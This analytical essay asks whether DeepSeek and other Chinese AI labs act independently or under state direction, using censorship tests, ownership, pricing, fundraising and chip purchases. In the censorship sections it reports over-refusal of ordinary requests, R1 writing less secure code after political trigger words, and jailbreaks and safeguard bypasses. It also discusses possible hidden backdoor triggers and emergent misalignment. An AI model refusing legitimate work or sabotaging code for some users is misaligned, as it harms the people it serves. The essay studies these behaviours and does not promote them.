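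Some of the risks do not depend on who controls the labs. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argued in June that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", because foreign users become dependent on the models and inherit their biases and security flaws. If that is right, an American agency could reasonably avoid DeepSeek's models even if it believed that Liang was entirely independent. However, a company can keep running weights it has already downloaded, so it would mainly risk losing access to later versions.

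### The accusers' motives and secret evidence

Many of the accusers would benefit if people believed them. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, which charges much less. Fenkell (2026), head of policy at the American company Scale AI, testified at a House hearing on DeepSeek. The hearing was also about building a secure US technology base, from which Scale AI could profit. Members of Congress want support for their own policies. Two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to back cheap American models to counter Chinese ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

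These motives are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they do not make the accusations false. OpenAI is well placed to notice someone copying its models because it runs them. The government's incentives also conflict. If diplomacy can delay a listing that several agencies have approved, the lack of a listing is poor evidence that DeepSeek is innocent.

Much of the evidence is secret as well. The November report has a classified annex, and the chairmen relied partly on classified briefings. If an agency learned of DeepSeek's military work from an informant or an intercepted message, publishing the details could endanger the informant or end the agency's access to such messages. American officials correctly warned in early 2022 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, although they kept much of their evidence secret.

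They were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, also on the basis of secret intelligence. Outsiders cannot tell from a confident statement whether it is correct. They cannot check whether two reports come from one source, or whether "support" means a research contract or a phone call about installing a model. In the WuXi case, the Department of Defense's findings did not hold up once a judge could read the documents behind them.

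The June 2025 statement is therefore some evidence that DeepSeek has knowingly helped the army, but much weaker evidence than a published contract would be. Officials could make it more convincing without exposing an informant. Many PLA tenders are public when they first appear, so the State Department could list some of the 150 references and say which led to a sale by DeepSeek itself. The army might respond by hiding future tenders, so officials have reason to publish only a few old ones.

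## What tests of the models' answers show

Anyone can question a chatbot, so outsiders can check claims about political control of DeepSeek's models without secret intelligence. All the tests show that Chinese models withhold or slant answers on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive. But Chinese law requires this of every company that offers a chatbot to the public in China. The tests would reveal more about whom a lab answers to only if they found political behaviour that the law does not explain, or behaviour that differs between labs with different owners.

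### How researchers measure political alignment

A test's result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu used 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. *R1dacted* (2025) instead collected 10,030 prompts because DeepSeek's R1 model censored them. That is a good way to study how R1 censors, but it cannot show how often it does so.

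Researchers then decide what to count. Refusals are the easiest to count, but a model can also give an evasive or false answer. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Counting refusals can also mislead. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that in some apparent refusals to discuss politicians, the model did not know who the person was.

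Comparing answers in Chinese and English helps separate possible causes. Censors have removed a lot from the Chinese internet, so a model that learned from it may lack some facts even if nobody trained it to refuse. If this were the main cause, Chinese models should answer much more freely in English. Pan and Xu found that they refused somewhat less in English, but the gap between Chinese and American developers' models was much larger than the gap between languages.

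### The downloaded model and the hosted service

Censorship can come from the model's weights or from separate software around the model. Fortune (2025) reported that R1, in DeepSeek's own app, began to write about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre before an apology replaced the text. The model had produced an answer, so a separate filter must have removed it. DeepSeek's API also had a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through the API on 646 sensitive topics and 20 harmless ones, and the API sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

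R1 also censors without these filters. The American security company CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, without DeepSeek's app or API. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned. It often planned the code in detail in its visible reasoning, then declined to help. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's censorship carries over to smaller models trained on its answers.

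Outsiders can remove much of this censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that altered R1 so that it answered sensitive questions, while largely keeping its performance on other tasks. But some of the slant may survive. In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report with funding from a Swedish government agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues write that "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's models still framed answers as the Party would.

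Foreign companies that run R1 on their own servers still get some of its censorship. This is probably because training a single model for all markets is cheaper. DeepSeek could intend to censor foreigners, but publishing weights that anyone can edit would be a poor way to do it.

### How large the differences are

Pan and Xu put each question to nine models in up to 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply less capable or more cautious about everything. Pan and Xu suspect regulation is an important cause, but say their study cannot establish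 this.

In a more recent experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models to help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only whether it took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented town.

| Share of English requests refused | In China | Abroad | Invented town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

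The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, so a model can show this pattern even when no Chinese regulator oversees its developer. But the effect was far larger in the Chinese models, where it shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20 when the requests were in Chinese.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help organise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% of requests even to organise support for the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors left up a lot of criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organise. The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42% of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone.

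DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions praising Mao are nearby. Such overblocking is slightly more likely from a private company protecting itself than from a lab under close state direction. Officials have a reason to allow some public criticism, because they can learn about local problems from it, while a lab gains little by allowing it and risks a penalty. But government bodies can be overcautious too, so this is weak evidence.

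The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, measures how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party claims that it considers inaccurate or misleading. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these claims, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The rates were still fairly low, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek-V3.1, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The result depends on which claims CAISI chose to include, and the announcement had a political purpose, since it quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates".

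In November 2025 CAISI ran an expanded version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot. It found that Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots with just over 100 prompts, found almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The two tests used different models and measures. The choice of measure matters even within one study. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models evaded 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, against 2% in English, and a count of refusals alone would have missed these evasions.

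CAISI has published no comparable figures for DeepSeek's newer models. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost but contains no censorship score (CAISI). CAISI later set out to examine the capabilities, security and safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (CAISI).

### The claim that DeepSeek censors 85% of answers

The best-known figure about DeepSeek's censorship comes from a much cruder test. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on China wrote that DeepSeek reportedly alters or suppresses answers on politically sensitive topics "in 85% of cases". The committee's only cited source for the figure was a January 2025 blog post from Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models.

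For *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Promptfoo's chief executive, Webster, tested R1 with 1,360 prompts on subjects that he expected the Party to censor. He wrote some himself and generated the rest automatically. One asked how to get around media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. He sent the prompts through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. R1's stock refusals came without its usual visible reasoning, so he counted every answer without reasoning as censored. That gave 1,156 answers, or 85%.

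Webster wrote that the 15% of prompts R1 did not refuse were generally not specific enough to China. The 85% refusal rate therefore mostly measures how well he chose prompts that R1 would refuse. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the prompts on Pan and Xu's broader list.

The committee limited the claim to sensitive topics. The Taipei Times (2025) then reported, without that limit, that DeepSeek altered or suppressed "up to 85 percent of responses". Taiwan News reported that DeepSeek suppressed more than 85% of Taiwan-related content, but Webster had not measured either rate.

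Webster also found that simple rewording got around DeepSeek's censorship, and guessed that the private firm had done the "bare minimum" to satisfy the authorities. The weak censorship is little evidence that DeepSeek was reluctant to censor, because its other safeguards were weak too. When NIST used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

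### Whether the results follow ownership

No study has isolated the effect of ownership, but the existing tests include labs with very different backers. The table shows results for questions in Chinese alongside each lab's funding around the time of the test.

| Lab | Main source of money | Refusals (Pan and Xu) | Party talking points (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder | 36% | about 26% |
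| Moonshot (Kimi) | Outside investors, including state-backed funds | Not tested | about 26% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Listed company | Not tested | No higher than DeepSeek |
| Baidu (Ernie Bot) | Listed company | 32% | Not tested |
| Baichuan | Outside investors | 60% | Not tested |
| Zhipu (ChatGLM) | Outside investors, including state-backed funds | 10% | Not tested |

The results show no obvious link to ownership. DeepSeek, which its founder funded, scored about the same as Baidu in one test and Moonshot in the other. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found a slightly larger difference on sensitive topics, where Moonshot's Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, refused the least of the labs Pan and Xu tested, but its model dated from before the content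 rules took effect, which may explain the low score better than its ownership does.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none entirely free of official "information guidance". We would expect this if the same rules bind every lab. DeepSeek would censor its models whether it was independent, steerable or an arm of the state, so its censorship is almost no evidence of which it is.

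Models from a single lab can also differ a lot. *R1dacted* reports that DeepSeek-V3 censored only about 13% of the prompts that R1 censored. DeepSeek released the two models a month apart, under the same owner and the same law. Using only prompts that R1 censored exaggerates the gap, but the result still suggests that technical choices matter a great deal. If we test one model from each of two labs and find a difference, we therefore cannot attribute it to the labs' owners.

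One result might reflect a state holding. Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models only to classify political requests, not to help with them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi always complied. Doubao, ByteDance's model, refused 62 of 432 times, almost always when the request was about organising people in China. A state-owned company has a golden share in a ByteDance subsidiary, but ByteDance also runs some of China's largest consumer apps, so it has more to lose from offending regulators. One company is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

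A study that isolated ownership would need several models from each of several labs, all released at about the same time. It should include state-owned developers, such as China Telecom, which publishes its own TeleChat models. Researchers would run the downloaded weights themselves, to keep filters on hosted services from affecting the results, and would ask two sets of questions:

- Questions on subjects that the content rules cover, such as Tiananmen. All the labs should give similar answers, whoever owns them.
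- Questions on which the state has an interest but no published rule requires a particular answer, such as whether a foreign hospital should buy Huawei's chips or Nvidia's. If the slant increased with state ownership, content law would be a poor explanation.

Researchers could also compare DeepSeek's models from before and after it had outside investors. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, before the outside investment, and anyone can still download that model. Researchers could compare it with DeepSeek's later models and check whether Alibaba's models changed by as much over the same period. The small number of labs would still limit what they could conclude. Six labs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even a perfect split between state-backed and other labs would happen by chance one time in 20.

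### Insecure code after political trigger words

CrowdStrike's main finding is about the security of the code R1 writes, not about refusals. CrowdStrike gave R1 50 coding tasks and varied only the background, such as who the code was for or where they were based. It sent each task with each of 121 backgrounds five times, making 30,250 requests for each model it tested. Another AI model then graded how secure the code was. Compared with a human's grades on a sample of 85 answers, the grading model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

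When R1 was given no added background, 19% of its code was vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure. In a follow-up, the websites R1 built for Uyghurs repeatedly had severe flaws. One left the administrator's page, with its user data, open to anyone. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

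There are several possible explanations:

- DeepSeek could have trained R1 to sabotage groups that the Party dislikes. CrowdStrike thinks this unlikely, and the Tibet result supports that view. A control system in Tibet would normally belong to a Chinese operator, so the state would be weakening its own infrastructure.
- The effect could be an accident of political training. This is CrowdStrike's own suggestion. If R1 learned to associate these names with something bad, it might behave worse in general when they appear. Other researchers have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave elsewhere, which they call emergent misalignment.
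- R1 could have picked up the associations from ordinary text about conflict and repression. CrowdStrike also tested requests on behalf of the Islamic State, but its article does not report that result separately. If the code got just as bad there, Chinese politics would be a less likely cause.
- Chance could account for part of the effect. Each version of the background produced only 250 answers, and the most striking of 121 results will usually overstate the true effect. Chance is less likely to explain why several related triggers had significant effects.

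An accident of training seems the most likely explanation, but nobody outside DeepSeek can check this without the training data. Owners other than states can also affect a model's politics. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's finding alongside Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Content law and covert service

A lab would be serving the state covertly, and not just obeying content law, if it gave a model a hidden feature that helped the state and that no published rule required. Strong evidence of this would include a hidden trigger that made the model write code with flaws only Chinese intelligence could exploit, or a version for foreign users with secret instructions that the Chinese version lacked. None of these tests found either, but most did not check for them, and a well-hidden trigger is very hard to find in a model's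 weights.

Poor security is much weaker evidence. NIST found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. Chinese spies could exploit this weakness, but so could criminals or an American agency.

The CEIAS experiment found behaviour that went beyond protecting China's image. When asked about human rights or minorities in other countries, some Chinese models recited Beijing's official positions instead, sometimes without mentioning the country in question. These answers look more like unintended spillover from training than deliberate propaganda, because an answer about the wrong country is unlikely to persuade anyone.

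Colville and colleagues also describe subtler slanting in English, which is harder to dismiss. Chinese leaders have said that they want AI to spread China's message abroad, and a lab that trained its models to do so would be serving a state purpose. But the models could have picked up the same slant from their training data, where, as Pan and Xu note, official Chinese positions are common. On foreign policy, DeepSeek's model doesn't obviously follow Beijing's line. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested it on more than 400 international crises. Its choices resembled those of other models that tend to escalate conflicts, whereas China officially favours non-interference.

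The timing of changes in chatbots' answers could be more informative than the answers. Researchers could put the same questions to several labs' hosted chatbots every day. If all the chatbots changed their answers to one question within hours of each other, and no published rule or news event explained it, officials would probably have sent the labs a private instruction. That would be good evidence that the state can steer the labs, though not that any lab is an arm of the state.

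## What the labs' business choices show about their incentives

A lab that gives away its best models and turns down investors could be following its founder's tastes, a commercial plan or a government's wishes. Liang has described his motives in two long interviews and apparently in a meeting with investors. We can compare his statements with what DeepSeek did afterwards and with what labs with different owners did.

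### What Liang has said he wants

In 2023 Liang told Yu that curiosity drove the research and that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for it. He suspected that human thinking is essentially a language process, in which case human-like intelligence might emerge from language models. Venture capitalists want products early because they need to sell their stakes, which did not suit a lab that put research first.

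Venture capitalists were also reluctant to invest. Gülen reports that Liang approached several firms, some of them foreign, and that they worried about his lack of a plan to make money. DeepSeek's independence from investors therefore began partly as a necessity.

A year later Liang told the same journalist that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing its models, because rivals would catch up with a closed model anyway and the company's real advantage was its team's know-how. He said openness also helped with hiring, because researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He promised not to switch to closed models.

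Liang was holding off investors in early 2025 to keep control and protect the research, according to Gülen's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. Gülen adds that Chinese money could hurt DeepSeek's reputation abroad, but does not make clear whether this was Liang's concern. Gülen also quotes Liang as saying in a 2023 interview that he did not want to share control of his company. The translation of 于's 2023 interview contains no such sentence, so the quotation may be a paraphrase or an error.

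### The leaked investor meeting

Much more detail comes from a transcript that spread on Chinese social media in July 2026. It purports to record a closed online meeting on 20 May, in which Liang spoke to DeepSeek's first outside investors for 3 hours and 44 minutes (Beliūnas, 2026, *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*). Bloomberg had not verified the transcript when Fan and Li wrote about it, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The newsletter The Low Down published selected questions and answers in English, and warns that its translation may contain errors.

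The transcript is probably genuine in substance. Fan and Li's sources said that online reports of Liang's comments to investors had frustrated him, which would be an odd reaction if they were entirely made up. Bloomberg had separately reported that DeepSeek's managers told investors research would come before short-term profit. The numbers are less reliable because they come from a single recording that software transcribed and translated.

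Even an accurate transcript would show only what Liang chose to tell people who had just agreed to invest. *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a kuber.studio blog post on the full Chinese text, points out that indifference to profit is also an excellent sales pitch. DeepSeek's actions before it had investors are better evidence.

### Prices

DeepSeek started a price war in May 2024 with its V2 model, which cost about a seventieth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek charged slightly more than its costs and did not subsidise its prices or seek exorbitant profits.

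The transcript contains a more exact rule. DeepSeek buys a batch of processors, then sets the price of access so that the hardware pays for itself in ten months. If a server lasts five years, it brings in:

60 months ÷ 10 months = 6 times its purchase price

If it lasts only three years, the multiple is 3.6. Beliūnas notes that the sixfold figure fits the theoretical profit of 545% on running costs that DeepSeek published in early 2025, which implies revenue of about 6.5 times cost. This is slight evidence that the transcript is authentic, though a forger could have started from the published figure.

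A sixfold return on hardware is too high to count as "slightly more than its costs", even though it also has to cover research and salaries. DeepSeek's models are cheap to run, so it can undercut its rivals and still make money on each sale. Its low prices are therefore weak evidence that Liang is sacrificing profit, and they give no reason to suspect a hidden state subsidy.

His reported remark that he could double prices and roughly double revenue is better evidence of sacrifice. He also said that DeepSeek had cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been, and that employees cheered. He explained this as strategy, arguing that a company content with 1% of the industry's value will beat one that wants 10%. kuber.studio objects that this works only where customers can switch easily, and that Apple has kept high margins for decades because its customers rarely switch.

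Liang's two claims are also hard to reconcile. If customers would pay double without leaving, they do not switch easily, and low prices gain him less than he suggests. He may be thinking further ahead, or he may just like low prices. An investor with voting rights would probably have asked him which of these explained his pricing.

### Open weights and neglected customers

DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them commercially for free. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that a company running a DeepSeek model on its own servers earns DeepSeek nothing. Most revenue comes from businesses that buy access online. In the May meeting Liang mentioned revenue of a few hundred million US dollars from business customers in 2026. He called selling access a fallback that could support a listed company if technical progress stopped.

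Accounts of the meeting differ on how firmly Liang promised to keep DeepSeek's models open. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that DeepSeek is "likely" to keep its most advanced models open, while kuber.studio reports that he refused to close them "ever". DeepSeek has kept the promise so far, but the weaker wording leaves Liang room to change his mind.

DeepSeek's treatment of consumers also matches Liang's words. The company gained a huge number of users from R1 in early 2025 but made little effort to keep them. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said DeepSeek had considered shutting down its consumer products but kept them running because the users were so loyal. He compared such users to sesame seeds and AGI to the watermelons further on.

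This behaviour is good evidence that Liang cares more about research than about quick revenue, because it began long before DeepSeek had outside investors to impress. It is much weaker evidence about the state's influence. Officials want Chinese models to spread abroad, so DeepSeek would have released R1 whether it was following Liang's own wish to publish or state orders.

kuber.studio also doubts that restraint cost DeepSeek much. High-Flyer paid for the hardware, export controls limited how many chips DeepSeek could buy, and Chinese consumers rarely pay for chatbots. A lab in that position gives up less than it seems to when it declines to build a popular app.

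### The turn to outside money

Liang once stood for "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", in the words of a Chinese article that Sinocism (2026) translated. By late 2026 DeepSeek had raised money twice, was selling to businesses and was preparing to list its shares.

Rising costs explain most of DeepSeek's fundraising. 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026) reports that DeepSeek wanted the money for computing, model development and staff. According to 智东西, it doubled the second round partway through because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and because it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), citing earlier reports, says the company is also building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. An analyst quoted in that article expects most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion parameters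 in 2027, compared with a little over 2 trillion for DeepSeek now.

DeepSeek could not have paid for this from sales. Other investors put in about 135 billion yuan (roughly $20 billion). At $500 million a year in sales, DeepSeek would need 40 years to take in that much, even before expenses. High-Flyer was a weaker source of money than before because several of its main funds had underperformed since 2022.

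The company also needed to keep its researchers. ByteDance and Xiaomi had hired some of them away, according to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026). In September DeepSeek had about 300 employees and planned to hire 150 more. Liang called a stable team DeepSeek's "only core interest". To take part in the funding, investors reportedly had to promise not to poach DeepSeek's researchers or finance their spin-offs, an unusual promise for investors to make to a founder.

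Liang was less clear about whether a lack of money was holding the research back. He told investors DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality labelled data as American labs, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. Two questions later, he said that the bottleneck was time and that DeepSeek already had enough capital to expand as fast as possible.

DeepSeek's listing plans are fairly advanced. The company aimed to finish the accounts required for an application by the end of December, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO*. By September, CITIC Securities was examining the company's affairs, but the two had not yet signed the formal agreement that starts the process. When an investor asked Liang how he would balance research against the demands of public shareholders, he said he wanted both.

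There are no reports that officials pushed DeepSeek to take outside money. An independent firm with the same costs would probably have made the same choice, so we can infer little about state direction from the change. It does show that DeepSeek could do without investors only while frontier research was cheap enough for Liang to fund alone.

### Labs under other pressures

If ownership drives these choices, labs with demanding shareholders should publish less and charge more. The table compares DeepSeek with four rivals.

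| Lab | Who can press it for profit | Main business | Release of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Investors, nearly all without votes | Online access for businesses | Open since R1 |
| Zhipu | Public shareholders since January 2026 | State and business customers | Leading models open |
| MiniMax | Public shareholders since January 2026 | Consumer apps and online access | Recent models open |
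| Moonshot | Venture investors | The Kimi assistant and online access | Leading models open |
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Cloud computing | Many open, some leading ones closed |

A lab can release its models openly even if its founder answers to investors. Moonshot has venture investors and publishes its main models, and Zhipu and MiniMax kept publishing theirs after they listed on the stock market. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Chinese lab leaders speaking around an AI conference in Shanghai in July reported no government pressure to close their models and described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision.

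A simpler explanation for openness is that Chinese labs are behind. A lab that trails the best American models has less to lose by publishing and more need to attract foreign users. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates a January speech by Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, who warned that China's success with open models might be hiding a widening gap with closed American ones. If this explanation is right, Chinese labs of every kind will publish less once they lead.

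Alibaba's early reasons for publishing were practical. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of its Qwen models, said in January that the company released a small model because students could not afford to experiment on larger ones, and built a slightly larger model because phone makers asked for one. Unlike DeepSeek, Alibaba also has a cloud computing business, so it can profit when customers run a free model on its servers.

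Ownership probably explains more about how the labs use their resources. Lin said that his team used most of its computing power to meet delivery requirements. At DeepSeek, required tasks are supposed to take no more than half of researchers' time. Few voting shareholders would accept that arrangement in a company with growing losses. But some of the difference comes from the type of business, since a cloud company has to serve its customers whoever owns it.

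Size explains much of the difference in how Zhipu and ByteDance responded to DeepSeek's price cuts in 2024. Zhipu, a start-up that needed revenue, reduced the price of an entry-level product but kept charging high prices for models comparable to DeepSeek's. ByteDance, which could afford a loss, matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model.

One visible effect of having public shareholders is that managers have to explain their results in public, where competitors can hear them. MiniMax held an earnings call on its 2025 results, hosted by its director of investor relations, according to Futu. Liang's meeting with investors was private, and its host asked the audience not to share the numbers. When they leaked, Liang suspended the next round, which would be much harder to do if DeepSeek were listed.

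Founders of venture-backed labs can be enthusiastic about AGI too. Yang Zhilin, whose lab Moonshot has had venture investors throughout, said at the January event that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

### National champions and the hope of rescue

The state can affect a lab's incentives without giving it orders or subsidies. Graylin argues that DeepSeek has no conventional business model, and that its valuation rests on its fame as a national champion and on an expectation that the state will underwrite its success.

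DeepSeek's valuation is hard to justify by its sales. The second round put it at about 605 billion yuan ($90 billion), or 180 times revenue of $500 million. But investors could be paying for expected growth or a small chance of AGI, and Graylin gives no direct evidence that they are counting on a rescue. His claim about the business model also seems too strong, because DeepSeek sells access at a high margin.

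Liang told investors the opposite, that "the government won't give me a single cent" and that DeepSeek had to think about its survival. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally and suggests he wanted to reassure investors about his financial discipline. The remark is therefore weak evidence, though it would have been odd if he thought investors were relying on state support.

Both could be right, because officials could rescue a lab without leaving its founder in control. The chip group Tsinghua Unigroup defaulted on its debts in 2020. A state-backed consortium took it over and its businesses survived, but its chairman lost control. Liang could expect something similar if DeepSeek ran out of money. Investors might welcome such a rescue, but a founder who values control has a strong reason to avoid needing one.

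National-champion status has more immediate rewards. After R1, many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their systems, and some seem to have become paying customers. Local governments offer AI companies office space, some computing power and access to senior officials, but want shares in return. Graylin found that firms planning to expand abroad often resist giving up shares because they think state ownership will hurt them there. DeepSeek sold shares to state investors despite that risk, perhaps because its need for money was more pressing.

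### Domestic chips

The state's wishes seem to have changed DeepSeek's spending on chips more than its other spending. According to ChinaTalk's account of the transcript, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 processors. Liang said larger competitors needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

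If the quotation is accurate, it is also an admission relevant to the American smuggling allegations, although it leaves unclear which chips he meant and how DeepSeek would get them.

Liang had a commercial motive for buying Huawei's chips, as well as the aim of helping the national industry. That aim sounds like a state purpose, and he used phrases such as "historic mission" in this part of the meeting. He estimated that it takes four Huawei processors to match one of Nvidia's best, and that Huawei's are two years behind. He would still pay more for them, because export controls could leave him with no alternative. Helping Huawei improve gives DeepSeek a second supplier, and DeepSeek had reason to want better Huawei chips after it tried and failed to train on them in 2025.

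The state also influences who gets domestic chips. Triolo expects officials to work with SMIC, Huawei and other designers to allocate new capacity for advanced chips. A lab that had helped Huawei could hope for better treatment, even without a promise. DeepSeek has also begun to form financial ties with other parts of the chip industry. One of its funds bought about 175 million yuan of shares when the memory-chip maker CXMT listed, and CXMT invested in DeepSeek's second funding round.

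DeepSeek could therefore have bought the Huawei chips whether it is independent, open to steering by the state or an arm of the state. Turning down Nvidia chips that it could legally buy and afford would be more revealing, but Liang told investors that he wanted as many Nvidia chips as possible.

### A possible reward for publishing early

The draft export rules of October 2026 may give labs a new reason to publish. They would exempt technology that is already public and grant automatic licences for open releases, while a lab that installs a closed model on a foreign customer's servers would need an ordinary licence.

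Suppose a lab has a model that will probably rank in the world's top ten. If it publishes the weights before the rules take effect, it can keep offering the model. If it spends two more months testing, it will need a licence, and officials could have made the licensing process slower by then. A lab that fears this will publish sooner.

The effect may be small, because the draft controls don't cover online access, and a lab that earns its money that way can keep a model closed and still sell to foreigners. The incentive matters most to labs that already intend to publish, such as DeepSeek, and it affects when they publish more than whether they do. The ministries could weaken the incentive by setting a date after which new versions of even published models would need a licence.

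In July, lab leaders said that nobody was pressing them to close their models, while the press reported that officials were considering export limits. Graylin suggested that the labs might not know what officials were considering, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the planned limits might be narrower than a general move to closed models. The October draft fits the last explanation best.

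### Who asks for safety testing

A lab cannot recall published weights, so an early release matters more if nobody has tested the model for dangerous abilities. A company's owners could insist on such tests. DeepSeek's investors mostly lack the votes to do so, and they do not seem to have wanted to either. None of the 13 questions that The Low Down published concerns safety, and ChinaTalk reports that the dangers of AGI did not come up in the meeting.

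More powerful investors might therefore have changed little. They would probably have asked for revenue sooner, and that pressure can shorten testing as easily as a founder's impatience can. Investors may start to care about safety if an accident could cost them money, for example through lawsuits or a ban in a large market.

Liang's own priorities do not fill the gap. He told investors that the next model should first of all help DeepSeek build the one after it, and that progress might become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research. Many Western researchers consider this feedback a serious danger. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of Western labs signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing it. According to kuber.studio, the organisers did not accept signatures from Chinese companies, so we can't tell whether anyone at DeepSeek would have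 signed.

Regulators' demands are mainly about content. Graylin's contacts said that Chinese officials understand "safety" largely as security and control of information. They pay less attention to the risk of AI helping people with weapons, and very little to the risk of humans losing control of AI. The labs treat safety as compliance and already find the rules burdensome. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make labs cut corners on testing. That may be partly true, but the argument also helps companies that want more chips.

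Triolo, writing in the same collection, is more optimistic. He describes a growing network of Chinese evaluators, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform. Another group, in Beijing, studies catastrophic risks and AI agents that act on their own. He also thinks Xi's July speech showed that the leadership now takes AI safety more seriously.

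The two accounts are compatible, because a country can have good evaluators even if no lab has to let them test its models. Triolo himself found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can legally require DeepSeek or Alibaba to hand over a model before release. The laboratory also develops competing models, which gives it an interest in the results. In Bovens's terms, these evaluators can pass judgement, but they cannot yet demand an explanation or impose consequences.

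### Commitments and independent assessments

Chinese labs have made some voluntary safety commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments from a national industry alliance to test their models for risks and to be open about their safety work. Zhipu had gone further in May 2024 as the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to define the level at which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Neither set of commitments includes a penalty for breaking them.

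DeepSeek has published some safety results. In a 2025 Nature article, its researchers rated R1's safety as moderate and comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found R1 considerably safer with the risk filter that DeepSeek uses in its own service, but people who download the model's weights do not get that filter. The American government got much less favourable results when it tested how easily users could bypass DeepSeek's safeguards.

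The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, compared several companies in its AI Safety Index of December 2025:

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu, Meta, xAI | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

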